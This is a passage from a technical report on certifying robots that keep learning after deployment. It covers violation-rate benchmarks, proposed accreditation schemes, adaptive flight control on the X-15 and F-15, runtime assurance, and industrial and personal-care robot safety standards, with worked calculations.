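If a rule limits force to 20 newtons and the robot's force peaks at 26, the margin is −6, meaning the robot broke the rule by 6 newtons. A peak of 18 would leave a margin of 2. Fan and colleagues found that fifteen policies with average success above 90% on tabletop tasks broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of attempts. On simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts included at least one violation. The rules include a ban on disturbing nearby objects, so not every violation would hurt someone. But a fleet rewarded only for completing tasks could learn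 from successful attempts that broke rules as if nothing were wrong with them.

### ARC and CRAB

In September 2026, Eide and Holt proposed in *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance) to combine tests of this kind with approval of the whole robot. Both men work with Wybe Labs, a company in Norway and the United States. They mainly argue that showing a robot is able to do something does not settle whether it is allowed to do it in a particular place.

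Under ARC, the exact version of the AI model that the robot will use would first have to pass ASIMOV-Agentic. An independent body would then assess the complete robot under CRAB, the Cognitive Robotics Accreditation Benchmarks. Finally, under Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA), the site operator and a named responsible person would decide whether one robot may do one kind of task at one site.

ARC and CRAB are proposals that no regulator has adopted. Eide and Holt describe ARC as a starting point for review and testing. CRAB, a draft from Wybe Labs, does not yet fully specify how assessors should build scenarios, score them or check that different assessors agree. Two bodies could therefore assess the same robot and reach different results.

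CRAB would score a robot on eight abilities, including planning, correcting itself and generalising to unfamiliar situations. In healthcare, staying within safety limits and authority and explaining decisions would each count double and have a minimum score. For example, if a care home resident asks for insulin, the robot should recognise that it is not allowed to hand out medicine, refuse politely, call a nurse and record what happened.

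Eide and Holt cite the violation rates in ASIMOV-2.0 as evidence that leading models fail at this. That seems wrong, because those rates mostly concern physical limits such as weight and grip, and a model that misjudges a gripper's reach could still correctly identify who may give out insulin. The rates also date from September 2025.

Under the scheme, a robot's result does not depend only on its average score. In an invented example, a meal-delivery robot averages 857 but scores 720 for generalisation, below the assessor's minimum of 750. It therefore gets a conditional result and works under closer supervision. Generalisation is probably the most important score for a robot that learns, but it measures how well the robot handles new situations on the day of the test, not what it will learn from them.

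CRAB certificates would expire, but Eide and Holt do not say when. LEA goes further and limits a robot's autonomy according to how it learns.

| How the robot learns | Highest autonomy under LEA |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | Limited high autonomy |
| Updates that its maker tests before release | Limited high autonomy |
| Learning on site | Conditional autonomy |
| Learning across a fleet | Supervised tasks, unless each site controls its updates |

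The limits are a sensible precaution, but they are based on the type of learning rather than on what the robot has learned. They also treat a frozen model and a tested update alike, which is reasonable only if the tests are good.

Eide and Holt propose that a robot in a care home complete at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it earns conditional autonomy. That allows one intervention in 400 hours. Even with none, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate at 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. The robot would need 1,200 hours without an intervention to show that it meets the limit. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated their figures empirically.

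### When to test again

Retesting on fixed dates is the easiest rule to enforce, since it requires no measurements. Scheduled tests can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, including changes in the surroundings of a robot that no longer learns. But a fixed schedule doesn't match the pace of learning. The hospital robot changed its daytime route after seven quiet nights, so an annual test could leave the mistake in place for almost a year.

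A measured change in behaviour is a better reason to retest a robot that learns. The maker could keep a fixed set of $N$ scenarios and run it on every new version. If $d_0(s_i)$ is what the certified version chose in scenario $s_i$, and $d_k(s_i)$ is what version $k$ chooses, the share of changed decisions is

$$D_k = \frac{\text{number of scenarios in which } d_k(s_i) \neq d_0(s_i)}{N}.$$

If $D_k$ exceeds an agreed limit, the assessor tests the robot again. The maker has to compare each weekly update with the certified version. If the maker compared it only with the previous update, a robot that changed 1% of its decisions each week could change about half of them within a year without exceeding a 2% limit.

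Suppose the set included daytime trips with both corridors open. The certified hospital robot would always choose B, but after seven quiet nights the updated robot would switch to A every time. The maker would notice before the robot set off in the morning. Under LEA, a near miss would also suspend the robot's permission automatically, but at a 15% risk per trip, the first would take about seven daytime trips on average. For movements, the margins from signal temporal logic would be more informative than a count of changed decisions, because a drop from 8 newtons to 2 would warn the maker while the robot was still within its limit.

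A changed decision isn't necessarily worse, so the retest checks whether it is. Missing a dangerous change is more worrying than flagging a harmless one. If the set contains no daytime trips through corridor A, $D_k$ could stay at zero while the robot became dangerous. Makers may also train on the test, deliberately or not. Jindal and colleagues achieved the lowest violation rate on their picture test after training a model on just 200 examples that they had made in the same way as the test. The improvement may be real, but an assessor would want to confirm it with scenarios the developer has never seen.

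A new setting should lead to a retest even if the robot's decisions haven't changed, because the same decision can be safe in one building and dangerous in another. Eide and Holt would not let experience from a care home count towards permission to work in a private household. Smaller changes are harder to classify. Few people would call a closed corridor a new setting, yet the hospital robot went wrong because corridor B was closed. A safety model of the kind Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed could list "both corridors are open" as an assumption, and a monitor would then raise the alarm on the first night.

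It is probably best to retest a robot after a measured change or a move, and by a fixed date if neither occurs. This is practical for scenarios that run on a computer. Supervised hours are harder to repeat, because 400 hours take more than two weeks even if the robot works day and night, and a maker that updates its robots every week would never complete them on a single version.

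## Adaptive aircraft and the rule that learning stops before approval

Aviation has mostly avoided the question of when to retest a learning system, because its authorities approve systems that have stopped learning. The field does have experience with adaptive aircraft. In the 1960s, NASA flew a rocket plane with a self-adjusting control system, and in the 2000s it flew a fighter jet with neural networks that learned during flight.

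### The X-15

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15 could then climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for its tail surfaces to push against, and return to dense air minutes later. This made it hard to choose the gain, which determines how far the surfaces move for a given error in the plane's motion. A gain that works in dense air is much too low in thin air.

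The pilot selected the gain on two of the three X-15s, while an adaptive system called the MH-96 set it automatically on the third. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate, close to instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. The designers therefore didn't need accurate knowledge of the plane's aerodynamics. The system still worked when an experimental coating made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other.

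The system proved reliable over 65 flights, but its gain often differed from the ideal value. Stick movements and electrical noise could push the gain too low, and at other times it rose too high. On two flights the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the system was using all the available movement of the tail surfaces to correct the pitch.

The third X-15 crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, electrical arcing in a wing-tip experiment disturbed the plane's systems. Warning lights came on, but ground control kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. The plane drifted sideways, and Adams seems to have misread a display that had two modes. He reported a spin about four minutes after launch. The plane came out of the spin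 into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive system began driving the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The plane started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the oscillation destroyed the plane. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. Ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it early. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. One accident with so many causes is weak evidence of how dangerous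 adaptation is in general.

### The F-15 that learned in the air

The crash nevertheless dampened research on adaptive control, according to Burken, Hanson and colleagues in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. They took part in NASA's return to the subject, as did researchers from its Ames centre. Diana Spears told MIRI that a talk of hers had prompted a flurry of work on adaptive systems at Ames. In 2006 NASA began flying a modified F-15 whose neural networks were meant to keep a damaged plane controllable.

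The networks did not fly the plane by themselves. When the pilot moved the stick, a reference model worked out how fast the plane should pitch or roll, and a conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces. Damage makes that calculation wrong, so the plane might roll when the pilot only wants it to pitch. The networks learned a correction $U$ to the controller's commands:

$$U = W^{T}B, \qquad \dot{W} = -G\,\big(Z B + L\,|Z|\,W\big).$$

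Here $B$ is a list of inputs, such as the roll rate and the pilot's command, and $W$ holds the learned weights. The learning signal $Z$ depends on the gap between the desired and actual motion. $G$ sets the speed of learning, and $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero to limit their growth. Learning stopped when the gap was small enough, which kept the networks from adapting when the plane was working normally.

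To imitate damage, NASA's engineers held one half of the horizontal tail in a fixed position. Pilots then flew in close formation with another plane and rated the handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average rating was 4 without learning and 5 with the first version of the networks, so learning had made the plane harder to fly. A redesigned version scored 3. Burken and colleagues caution that they would need more ratings to be sure.

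The first version went wrong because one of its inputs was the conventional controller's correction, which rose and fell with the learning signal. The weight on that input kept growing, which had the same effect as raising the gain. Together with a delay of about a twentieth of a second, this made the plane prone to oscillations that the pilot's corrections reinforced. The engineers had proved that the errors and weights would stay within bounds, but an oscillation can stay within bounds, so the proof did not rule it out.

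### A monitor that reacted too late

The networks ran on a single computer with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that their main worry was a fault that would suddenly push a control surface to its limit and hold it there. The plane's flight computers therefore monitored a list of measurements. If the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) exceeded 12 degrees, for example, the computers switched the networks off and returned to conventional control.

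This was not enough. When the engineers introduced such a fault in pitch, apparently in simulation, the monitor switched the networks off at 6 g, six times the acceleration of gravity, but the plane's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The engineers judged the plane's response to a similar fault in roll unacceptable, but the monitor never triggered because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit.

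They added a limiter that monitored the networks' commands rather than the plane's motion and placed a moving window around each command. A command could change quickly within the window, but if it kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge. The networks then stopped learning, and if the command stayed at the edge for between a tenth and a quarter of a second, the flight computers switched them off. With this limiter, the same pitch fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

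In a few simulated runs with the most severe damage, when a pilot would need the networks, the limiter reacted too readily and switched them off almost as soon as they were on. The engineers avoided this by using recordings of real pilots' stick movements in the simulation instead of programmed ones.

In both the X-15 and the F-15, the pilot chose where to go, and the adaptive part tried to make the plane respond properly. Because neither the X-15's system nor the F-15's networks made evaluative decisions, limits were much easier to state. The F-15's reference model supplied the right response many times a second, and the engineers could express danger in quantities the plane already measured, such as accelerations and angles. A hospital robot has no reference model that gives the right corridor, and the danger depends on who is walking there.

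### Rushby's safety case

John Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009) explained why adaptive systems had not reached civil aviation. DO-178B, the main standard for aircraft software at the time, required developers to specify the software's behaviour completely and verify it. An adaptive system's requirements are deliberately incomplete, because it will learn some of its behaviour in flight. Rushby therefore proposed certifying adaptive systems with a safety case focused on the specific hazards that the learning component creates, rather than on showing that the component is "correct".

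Parts of such a case can take the form of a theorem,

$$A_1, \ldots, A_n, S \vdash C,$$

which means that if the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ hold, the design $S$ satisfies the safety claim $C$. Software can check the theorem, and it will not confirm a proof until the engineers have written down every assumption it needs.

Rushby demonstrated this with a common design in which two computers calculate the same command and a checker compares the results. It may seem obvious that the checker will notice if either computer makes an error. The software found a counterexample within a fraction of a second: both computers can make the same error. Further analysis showed that the design is safe only under three assumptions:

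- If both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If they receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- If they receive the same input, that input is correct.

Engineers can then look for evidence that each assumption holds, or have a monitor check it during flight. The example involves no learning, and Rushby left an adaptive one to future work.

Rushby thought that a passenger plane whose safety-critical functions adapted all the time would be especially hard to certify. He expected the plane to fly on conventional controls, with his monitor switching to adaptive ones only when the conventional ones could not cope, which is an unusual direction for such a switch. A regulator might accept an uncertain controller in a plane that would otherwise crash, but would worry greatly about switching to it by mistake. As an example of a mistaken safeguard, Rushby describes an American Airlines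 A300 whose software reset part of the plane's electronics in 1997 because it treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from it.

The monitor therefore has to be extremely reliable. Rushby argues that a simple, formally analysed monitor may be "possibly perfect", meaning that there is some probability that it will never fail. Suppose that probability is 0.999 and that a separate channel fails once in 1,000 demands. In a suitable design, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most

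$$(1 - 0.999) \times \frac{1}{1000} = 10^{-6}.$$

The rule of three implies that a maker would need about three million failure-free demands to show a failure rate below one in a million by testing the whole system, but only 3,000 to show the channel's share, a rate below one in a thousand. The rest depends on a judgement about how well the engineers built the monitor. Rushby adds that if a monitor can trigger adaptive behaviour, the calculation depends mostly on whether the monitor is perfect, so a very good second channel would not make up for a doubtful monitor.

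### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance usually switches in the opposite direction, from a learning controller to a conventional one, as on the F-15. It works in four steps:

1. An untrusted controller, which may be learning, proposes a movement.
2. A monitor measures the robot's situation, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
3. A switching condition tests whether a simple backup controller could still keep the robot safe if the untrusted controller did the worst thing it could before the next check.
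4. If the answer is no, the backup controller takes over. In many robots, it just brakes.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switching condition and the backup, but not the untrusted controller. A manufacturer could therefore retrain that controller every night without repeating the verification. Industrial robots also keep their safety controllers separate from the program that moves the arm.

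The switch has to happen early, as a stopping-distance calculation shows. Let the robot travel at speed $v$, and let $\tau$ be the longest delay before the brakes act, including the time between checks. During that delay, the untrusted controller might accelerate at up to $a$. If the brakes then slow the robot at a rate $b$, the backup must take over when the distance to an obstacle is still at least

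$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay, and the third is the braking distance. Suppose the hospital robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, has a delay of 0.3 seconds, and can brake and accelerate at 1 metre per second squared.

| Assumption | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| The robot keeps a steady speed until it brakes | 1.6 m |
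| It may accelerate during the delay | 2.1 m |
| It may accelerate, and a wet floor halves its braking | 3.7 m |
| It may accelerate on a dry floor, and a person walks towards it at 1 metre per second | 4.2 m |

A monitor designed for a dry floor and a stationary obstacle would switch 1.6 metres too late on a wet floor. The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false. The robot's sensors must also detect the obstacle by the time the monitor needs to switch, which they can't do if someone steps out of a doorway two metres ahead. The robot would therefore have to pass doors more slowly, even if its learned controller commanded a higher speed.

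The scheme depends on a backup action that is simple and safe. Braking usually qualifies for a small robot on wheels, but a plane cannot stop in the air, and a two-legged robot that cuts its power may fall on someone. Sometimes every option harms someone. If the hospital robot is carrying urgent medicine, stopping protects visitors in the corridor but delays the patient's treatment. The monitor would then have to weigh one risk against the other, which is the kind of decision that made the learned controller hard to verify.

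Damaged aircraft have the same problem. The F-15's damage was simulated, so the plane itself was sound. If part of the tail really jams, the conventional controller may no longer be a safe backup, which is why Rushby wanted to switch to the adaptive controller in such an emergency.

### Learned and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not set certification requirements. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes its warning that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" and so weaken its original safety profile. Slides from the FAA (2024) list the distinction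 among the roadmap's guiding principles, along with using existing regulation as far as possible. Relying on existing regulation favours learned AI because, as Rushby pointed out, existing certification assumes a final configuration that will not change in operation.

Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval, but not those that learn in operation. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and planned a second to adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Such a notice opens a consultation and does not bind manufacturers. Drafts of ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, also deal with models whose training ends before deployment.

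None of this bans learning in flight, but a manufacturer that wanted to certify it would first have to agree on a method with the authority. Few are likely to try while there is no settled way to certify even frozen models. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on US research that ran until September 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning of any kind with confidence.

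The line between learned and learning AI is also less clear for robots than it looks. If "static" refers only to the parameters, a robot with a frozen model and a growing store of memories counts as learned AI even though it behaves like learning AI. An assessor should therefore check whether anything that affects the robot's decisions can persist after a reset.

### What freezing secures and what it costs

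When a model is frozen before approval, its safety evidence continues to apply, so test hours accumulate instead of restarting with each update. After an accident, investigators can run the exact model that was in use. A robot that keeps learning may have changed since the accident, so investigators would need a saved copy of the earlier model.

The flight tests suggest that a frozen controller loses little performance while conditions stay within the range its designers planned for, and more outside it. Pilots rated the X-15s with fixed-gain control about as highly as the adaptive one in most phases of flight. NASA found the adaptive system clearly better only where the air was thin, including during early reentry. On the F-15, learning worsened the average rating by one point before the redesign and improved it by one point afterward.

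A change in surroundings can matter more for a robot that chooses between options. Suppose the hospital moves a busy clinic from corridor A to corridor B. The daytime chance of a near-collision falls to 1% in A and rises to 15% in B. The true costs are now 66 for A and 180 for B, but a frozen robot still uses its original figures of 120 and 96, so it keeps taking B. With one daytime trip a day, it would have about 55 near-collisions a year.

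A robot that kept learning would do better than the frozen one, which never corrects itself. If the learning robot gave its original estimate for B as much weight as 100 crossings, it would switch to A after about 40 trips and six near-collisions.

But the maker could freeze the model and still count near-collisions. After 20 trips, there would be about three. If the original 1% estimate were still right, the chance of three or more would be about one in 1,000, so the maker could set an alarm to go off at the third, well before the learning robot would have changed its route. If the alarm takes the frozen robot out of service, that robot is safer, because it has three near-collisions and the learning robot has six. But if it keeps working while its maker spends two months preparing and testing an update, it will have about nine more, and the learning robot is safer.

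A hospital can wait two months for a robot's update because its staff can carry the medicines in the meantime. If an aircraft's tail jams in flight, the pilot needs help immediately, so any learning that helps has to happen during that flight.

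## Industrial robot standards and the separate safety system

Most factory robots, unlike aircraft, can stop at any moment without endangering anyone, so engineers can keep safety separate from the task. A part of the robot that never learns limits how fast it moves, how hard it pushes and how close it comes to people, while the part that decides what to do may learn. As with runtime assurance in aircraft, an assessor can approve the fixed part without approving the learned one.

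### What a certificate for a robot arm covers

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard's first major revision since 2011, after nearly eight years of work, according to OEM Magazine. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that fit a robot with a tool and install it in a workplace.

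Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* defines a robot as the arm, its controller and the means of programming it, which ISO calls an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the "robot application", which includes the task program, the workpieces and supporting equipment. A maker can therefore certify an arm before anyone has decided what it will do. A learned policy that sends the arm its commands takes the place of the task program, so the arm's certificate doesn't cover the policy.

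The integrator has to assess the whole application, including hazards from the task, such as welding or laser cutting, but doesn't have to evaluate every choice the robot could make. If a fence keeps people out, or the arm reliably stops before anyone can reach it, the integrator can show that the arm won't hit anyone, whatever movement its software commands.

Part 1 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because an assessor can validate only an application as collaborative. An arm that works safely next to people when fitted with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade.

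The standard applies to workplaces closed to the public, where the operators are working adults. It doesn't apply to healthcare robots, household robots or service robots that the public can approach, so the hospital robot could not be certified under it, although its maker could use its method.

### Performance levels

When someone walks up to a robot, a laser scanner detects them, a safety controller sends a stop signal, and the brakes stop the arm. If any of these parts fails, the robot may keep moving. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, therefore grades each safety function by its average rate of dangerous failures, those that prevent it from working when needed.

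| Performance level (PL) | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The times are for a robot that runs day and night. A dangerous failure injures someone only if a person enters the robot's path before anyone finds the fault.

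Rather than test for the three million hours that PL d would require, makers calculate the rate from data about the parts. Suppose a safety function has two channels, either of which can stop the robot, and each fails dangerously at a rate λ of once per 100,000 hours. One channel alone would reach only PL a. If a self-test finds any fault within $t$ = 24 hours, both channels are out of action only if the second fails during that time. This happens at a rate of about

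$$2\lambda \times \lambda t = 2 \times 10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} \times 24 = 4.8 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}.$$

That would be better than PL e requires, but a single event such as an overheated cabinet can disable both channels. If 2% of failures disable both, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the function only reaches PL d. The result depends much more on whether the channels fail independently than on how reliable each one is. Cristal Standards (2026), a consultancy, lists five categories of architecture in ISO 13849 and notes that robots commonly use the top two, which provide redundancy and fault detection.

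The calculation doesn't work for a learned policy. Two copies of the same network will make the same mistake when they receive the same images, however reliable the computers are. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) call this kind of error a systematic failure in their joint technical report on AI (ISO/IEC, 2024). Such a failure has a definite cause, which engineers can remove only by changing the design or the way people make or use the product. Engineers control systematic failures through careful development and testing, but the results may no longer apply after the policy learns something new.

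### The protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring slows a robot down as someone approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement with an inner protective field, which ends at a distance $d_0$ from the robot, and a warning field around it, which ends at $d_1$. If the nearest person is at distance $d$, the robot runs at the fraction

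$$s(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le d_0 \\ (d-d_0)/(d_1-d_0) & \text{if } d_0 < d < d_1 \\ 1 & \text{if } d \ge d_1 \end{cases}$$

of its normal speed. The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. The formula for this first appeared in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), ISO has now moved it into an annex of ISO 10218 that is binding on anyone who claims to comply.

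As *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* sets out, the protective separation distance is a sum of six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is its stopping distance. $C$ is how far a hand or arm can reach into the field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

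Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Part of the sum | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the person | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Movement of the robot during its reaction time | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Stopping distance of the robot | Measured | 0.15 m |
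| Allowances for reach and measurement errors | Set in advance | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.09 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the total, so the result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. The 1.6 metres per second comes from another standard, ISO 13855, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies to a walking robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. That speed would reduce the distance in the example above to 0.77 metres, which is too short if someone walks in at a normal pace.

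The protective distance does not depend on what the robot has learned. Suppose a developer retrains a packing robot overnight, and it now picks up parts in a different order. It may swing towards the person beside it more often, and so stop more often, which would slow down the work. But the protective distance is still 1.09 metres, and the evidence for it is as good as it was before the retraining.

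This holds only if the separate safety system limits the robot to 1 metre per second, whatever speed the policy commands. If the new policy could drive the robot at 2 metres per second with the same braking, the robot would need 0.6 seconds and 0.6 metres to stop, and the required distance would rise to 2.12 metres.

### An arm certified in 2026

In February 2026 Mantis Robotics announced that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, had certified its MR-1 arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. D2P Magazine reports, from the company's press release, that the arm needs no fence and has 47 built-in safety functions, all rated PL d. It detects moving objects within its range and adjusts its speed.

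The MR-1 can move at up to 10 metres per second and has a reach of 0.9 metres. If it took 0.1 seconds to react, as in the example above, it could travel a metre at top speed before it began to brake. It therefore has to detect people and slow down well before they come close.

Mantis presents the arm as a foundation for safe AI robots and humanoids. That may be right, since a customer could retrain the software that chooses the arm's tasks without changing the safety functions. But the certificate doesn't cover whether that software makes the right choices, such as which part to put in each box.

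### How learning can get back into the sum

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that heat, wear, dirty sensors, heavier loads and different floors can change the terms of the sum during use. In its example, a robot at first needs about 1.9 metres of separation. If its reaction becomes 60 milliseconds slower, its braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared and the allowance for sensor error grows by 10 centimetres, it needs 2.86 metres. The weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. At a distance of 2 metres, the robot would now be 0.86 metres too close.

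Learning can cause some of these changes indirectly. A robot that learned to carry two boxes at a time, or to take a short cut across a wet floor, might need more room to stop. The engineer therefore has to calculate the stopping distance for the heaviest load and the worst floor the robot may encounter, and something other than the learned policy has to keep the robot within those limits.

Force limits have a similar weakness. If a robot presses on someone with 50 newtons through a pad of 1 square centimetre, the pressure is 50 newtons per square centimetre. Suppose it then learns to push tight-fitting parts into place with the tip of a screwdriver, which measures 0.05 square centimetres. If the tip presses on someone with the same force, the pressure is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, enough to cause a much worse injury without exceeding the force limit. The integrator would have to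 assess every tool and object the robot could learn to pick up.

Learning can directly affect how long a robot that balances on two legs takes to stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a study that placed a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, at the edge of a humanoid's workspace. Established methods can certify the sensors and the safety controller, but not yet the robot's own reaction. Its stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride. The researchers used the worst stopping time they measured, which is reasonable for a fixed policy. If the policy keeps learning, someone would have to measure the stopping time again.

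ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, writes that ISO published it in May 2025, but this appears to be a mistake. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, and *ARC*, the compliance proposal discussed earlier, still listed it as one in September. The draft imposes no requirements yet, and its scope statement contains nothing specific about learning after deployment.

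A maker could also let the robot learn its safety settings. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* presents a system that tracks where people stand around a robot and proposes new zones that might save space or time. This is harmless if an engineer checks each proposal. If the robot adopted the proposals by itself, it might detect no one near a door for forty nights and shrink the zone there, even though people use the door by day.

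### Harm within permitted motion

A separate safety system would make the hospital robot slow down and stop for the visitors in corridor A. Most of the robot's near-collisions would become delays, so the fixed system would compensate for much of the robot's learned mistake. This is a strong argument for the method, because nobody would need to find the mistake first.

The method offers much less protection when the harm doesn't come from the robot's motion. A robot can bring a patient the wrong medicine at a permitted speed, stop at the correct distance and hand it over gently. It can also find someone lying on the floor, stop 1.09 metres away and wait there without calling for help. In both cases, every safety function has worked correctly. A safety system that defines standing still as the safe state can't detect harm caused by a robot's failure to act.

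To see how large this gap could be, suppose a robot makes one delivery an hour and brings the wrong medicine once in 10,000 deliveries. That is 10⁻⁴ errors per hour, a hundred times the highest rate of dangerous failures that PL d allows. Neither figure measures injuries, since a nurse may notice the error and a faulty brake may harm no one. But improving the brakes from PL d to PL e would not reduce the delivery errors.

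*Physical AI* recommends looking for such hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts take each command a controller can give and ask whether it would be unsafe to omit it, give it, time it wrongly or continue it for too long. For the hospital robot, an analyst could list "does not call a nurse when someone has fallen" as an unsafe omission and require a call within 30 seconds. The analysis cannot guarantee that the list is complete. The robot would also have to recognise a fallen person, which probably requires a learned model, so meeting the requirement would no longer depend only on fixed parts. Some of the evidence that the robot meets it would have to come from the tests of judgement discussed earlier.

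Leaving task decisions out of certification makes more sense in a factory than in a hospital or a home. Factory workers are trained adults, and a wrong choice by a packing robot usually costs money rather than injuring anyone. In a hospital or a home, people may depend on the robot to choose correctly.

### Personal care robots

ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, deals more with what a robot decides. According to *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body BSI, the 2014 edition includes requirements to reduce the chance of incorrect decisions and to limit the harm if the robot makes one. For example, a robot that carries people should make sure its passenger is correctly seated before it sets off. Compliance is voluntary, though a court could use the standard as a benchmark after an accident.

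In guidance on the standard, ISO (2019) holds the manufacturer fully responsible for a robot's autonomous actions when people use it as intended, so the manufacturer must decide carefully which choices to leave to the robot. One worked example is a 150-kilogram home robot that fetches things for elderly people and pours drinks. The guidance limits it to harmless objects, which rules out knives and anything very hot. This limit is useful, but the robot has to recognise a knife to avoid handling it. If it recognises objects with a model that keeps learning, someone has to keep checking that it still recognises the objects it must avoid.

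The guidance also requires a new risk assessment from anyone who alters the software beyond the limits of use specified by the manufacturer. ISO gives the example of using a non-medical robot for a medical task. (A robot that dispenses medicine to patients may also have to meet medical device standards.) The rule works for a customer who installs new software, but it fits the hospital robot poorly. That robot kept doing the same job in the same building, and nobody altered its software, so its change of corridor would probably not have triggered a new assessment.

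The new edition of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, although Kolhar writes that ISO updated the standard in 2025. The 2014 edition (ISO, 2014) remains current until ISO publishes the new one. A public draft (ISO, 2024) extends the scope to robots that provide professional services, which could include a hospital delivery robot as long as it isn't a medical device. It also has a clause on "Autonomous decisions and actions", with separate parts on safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification and validation. An assessor could examine the robot's choices under that clause, but the draft lists no separate clause on learning after deployment.

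### Standards for AI in safety functions

A maker could also put a learned model inside the safety system, for example to distinguish people from other machines so that the robot stops less often. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, discourages some uses of this kind. It rates reliability in safety integrity levels (SIL), and SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as PL d. For SIL 2 and above, the software part of the 2010 edition classes two techniques as "not recommended": using AI to correct faults, and dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its software while running. A developer may still use them after justifying the choice and agreeing it with the assessor. The advice applies to safety-related software, so the maker can still change a task policy that the safety case doesn't rely on.

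IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, including ways to measure and test how well they fail safely. A maker could repeat such tests after every update to check whether the robot still stops when a sensor breaks. The tests would be less useful for a robot that has learned something false, because the fail-safe might not trigger when no part has broken.

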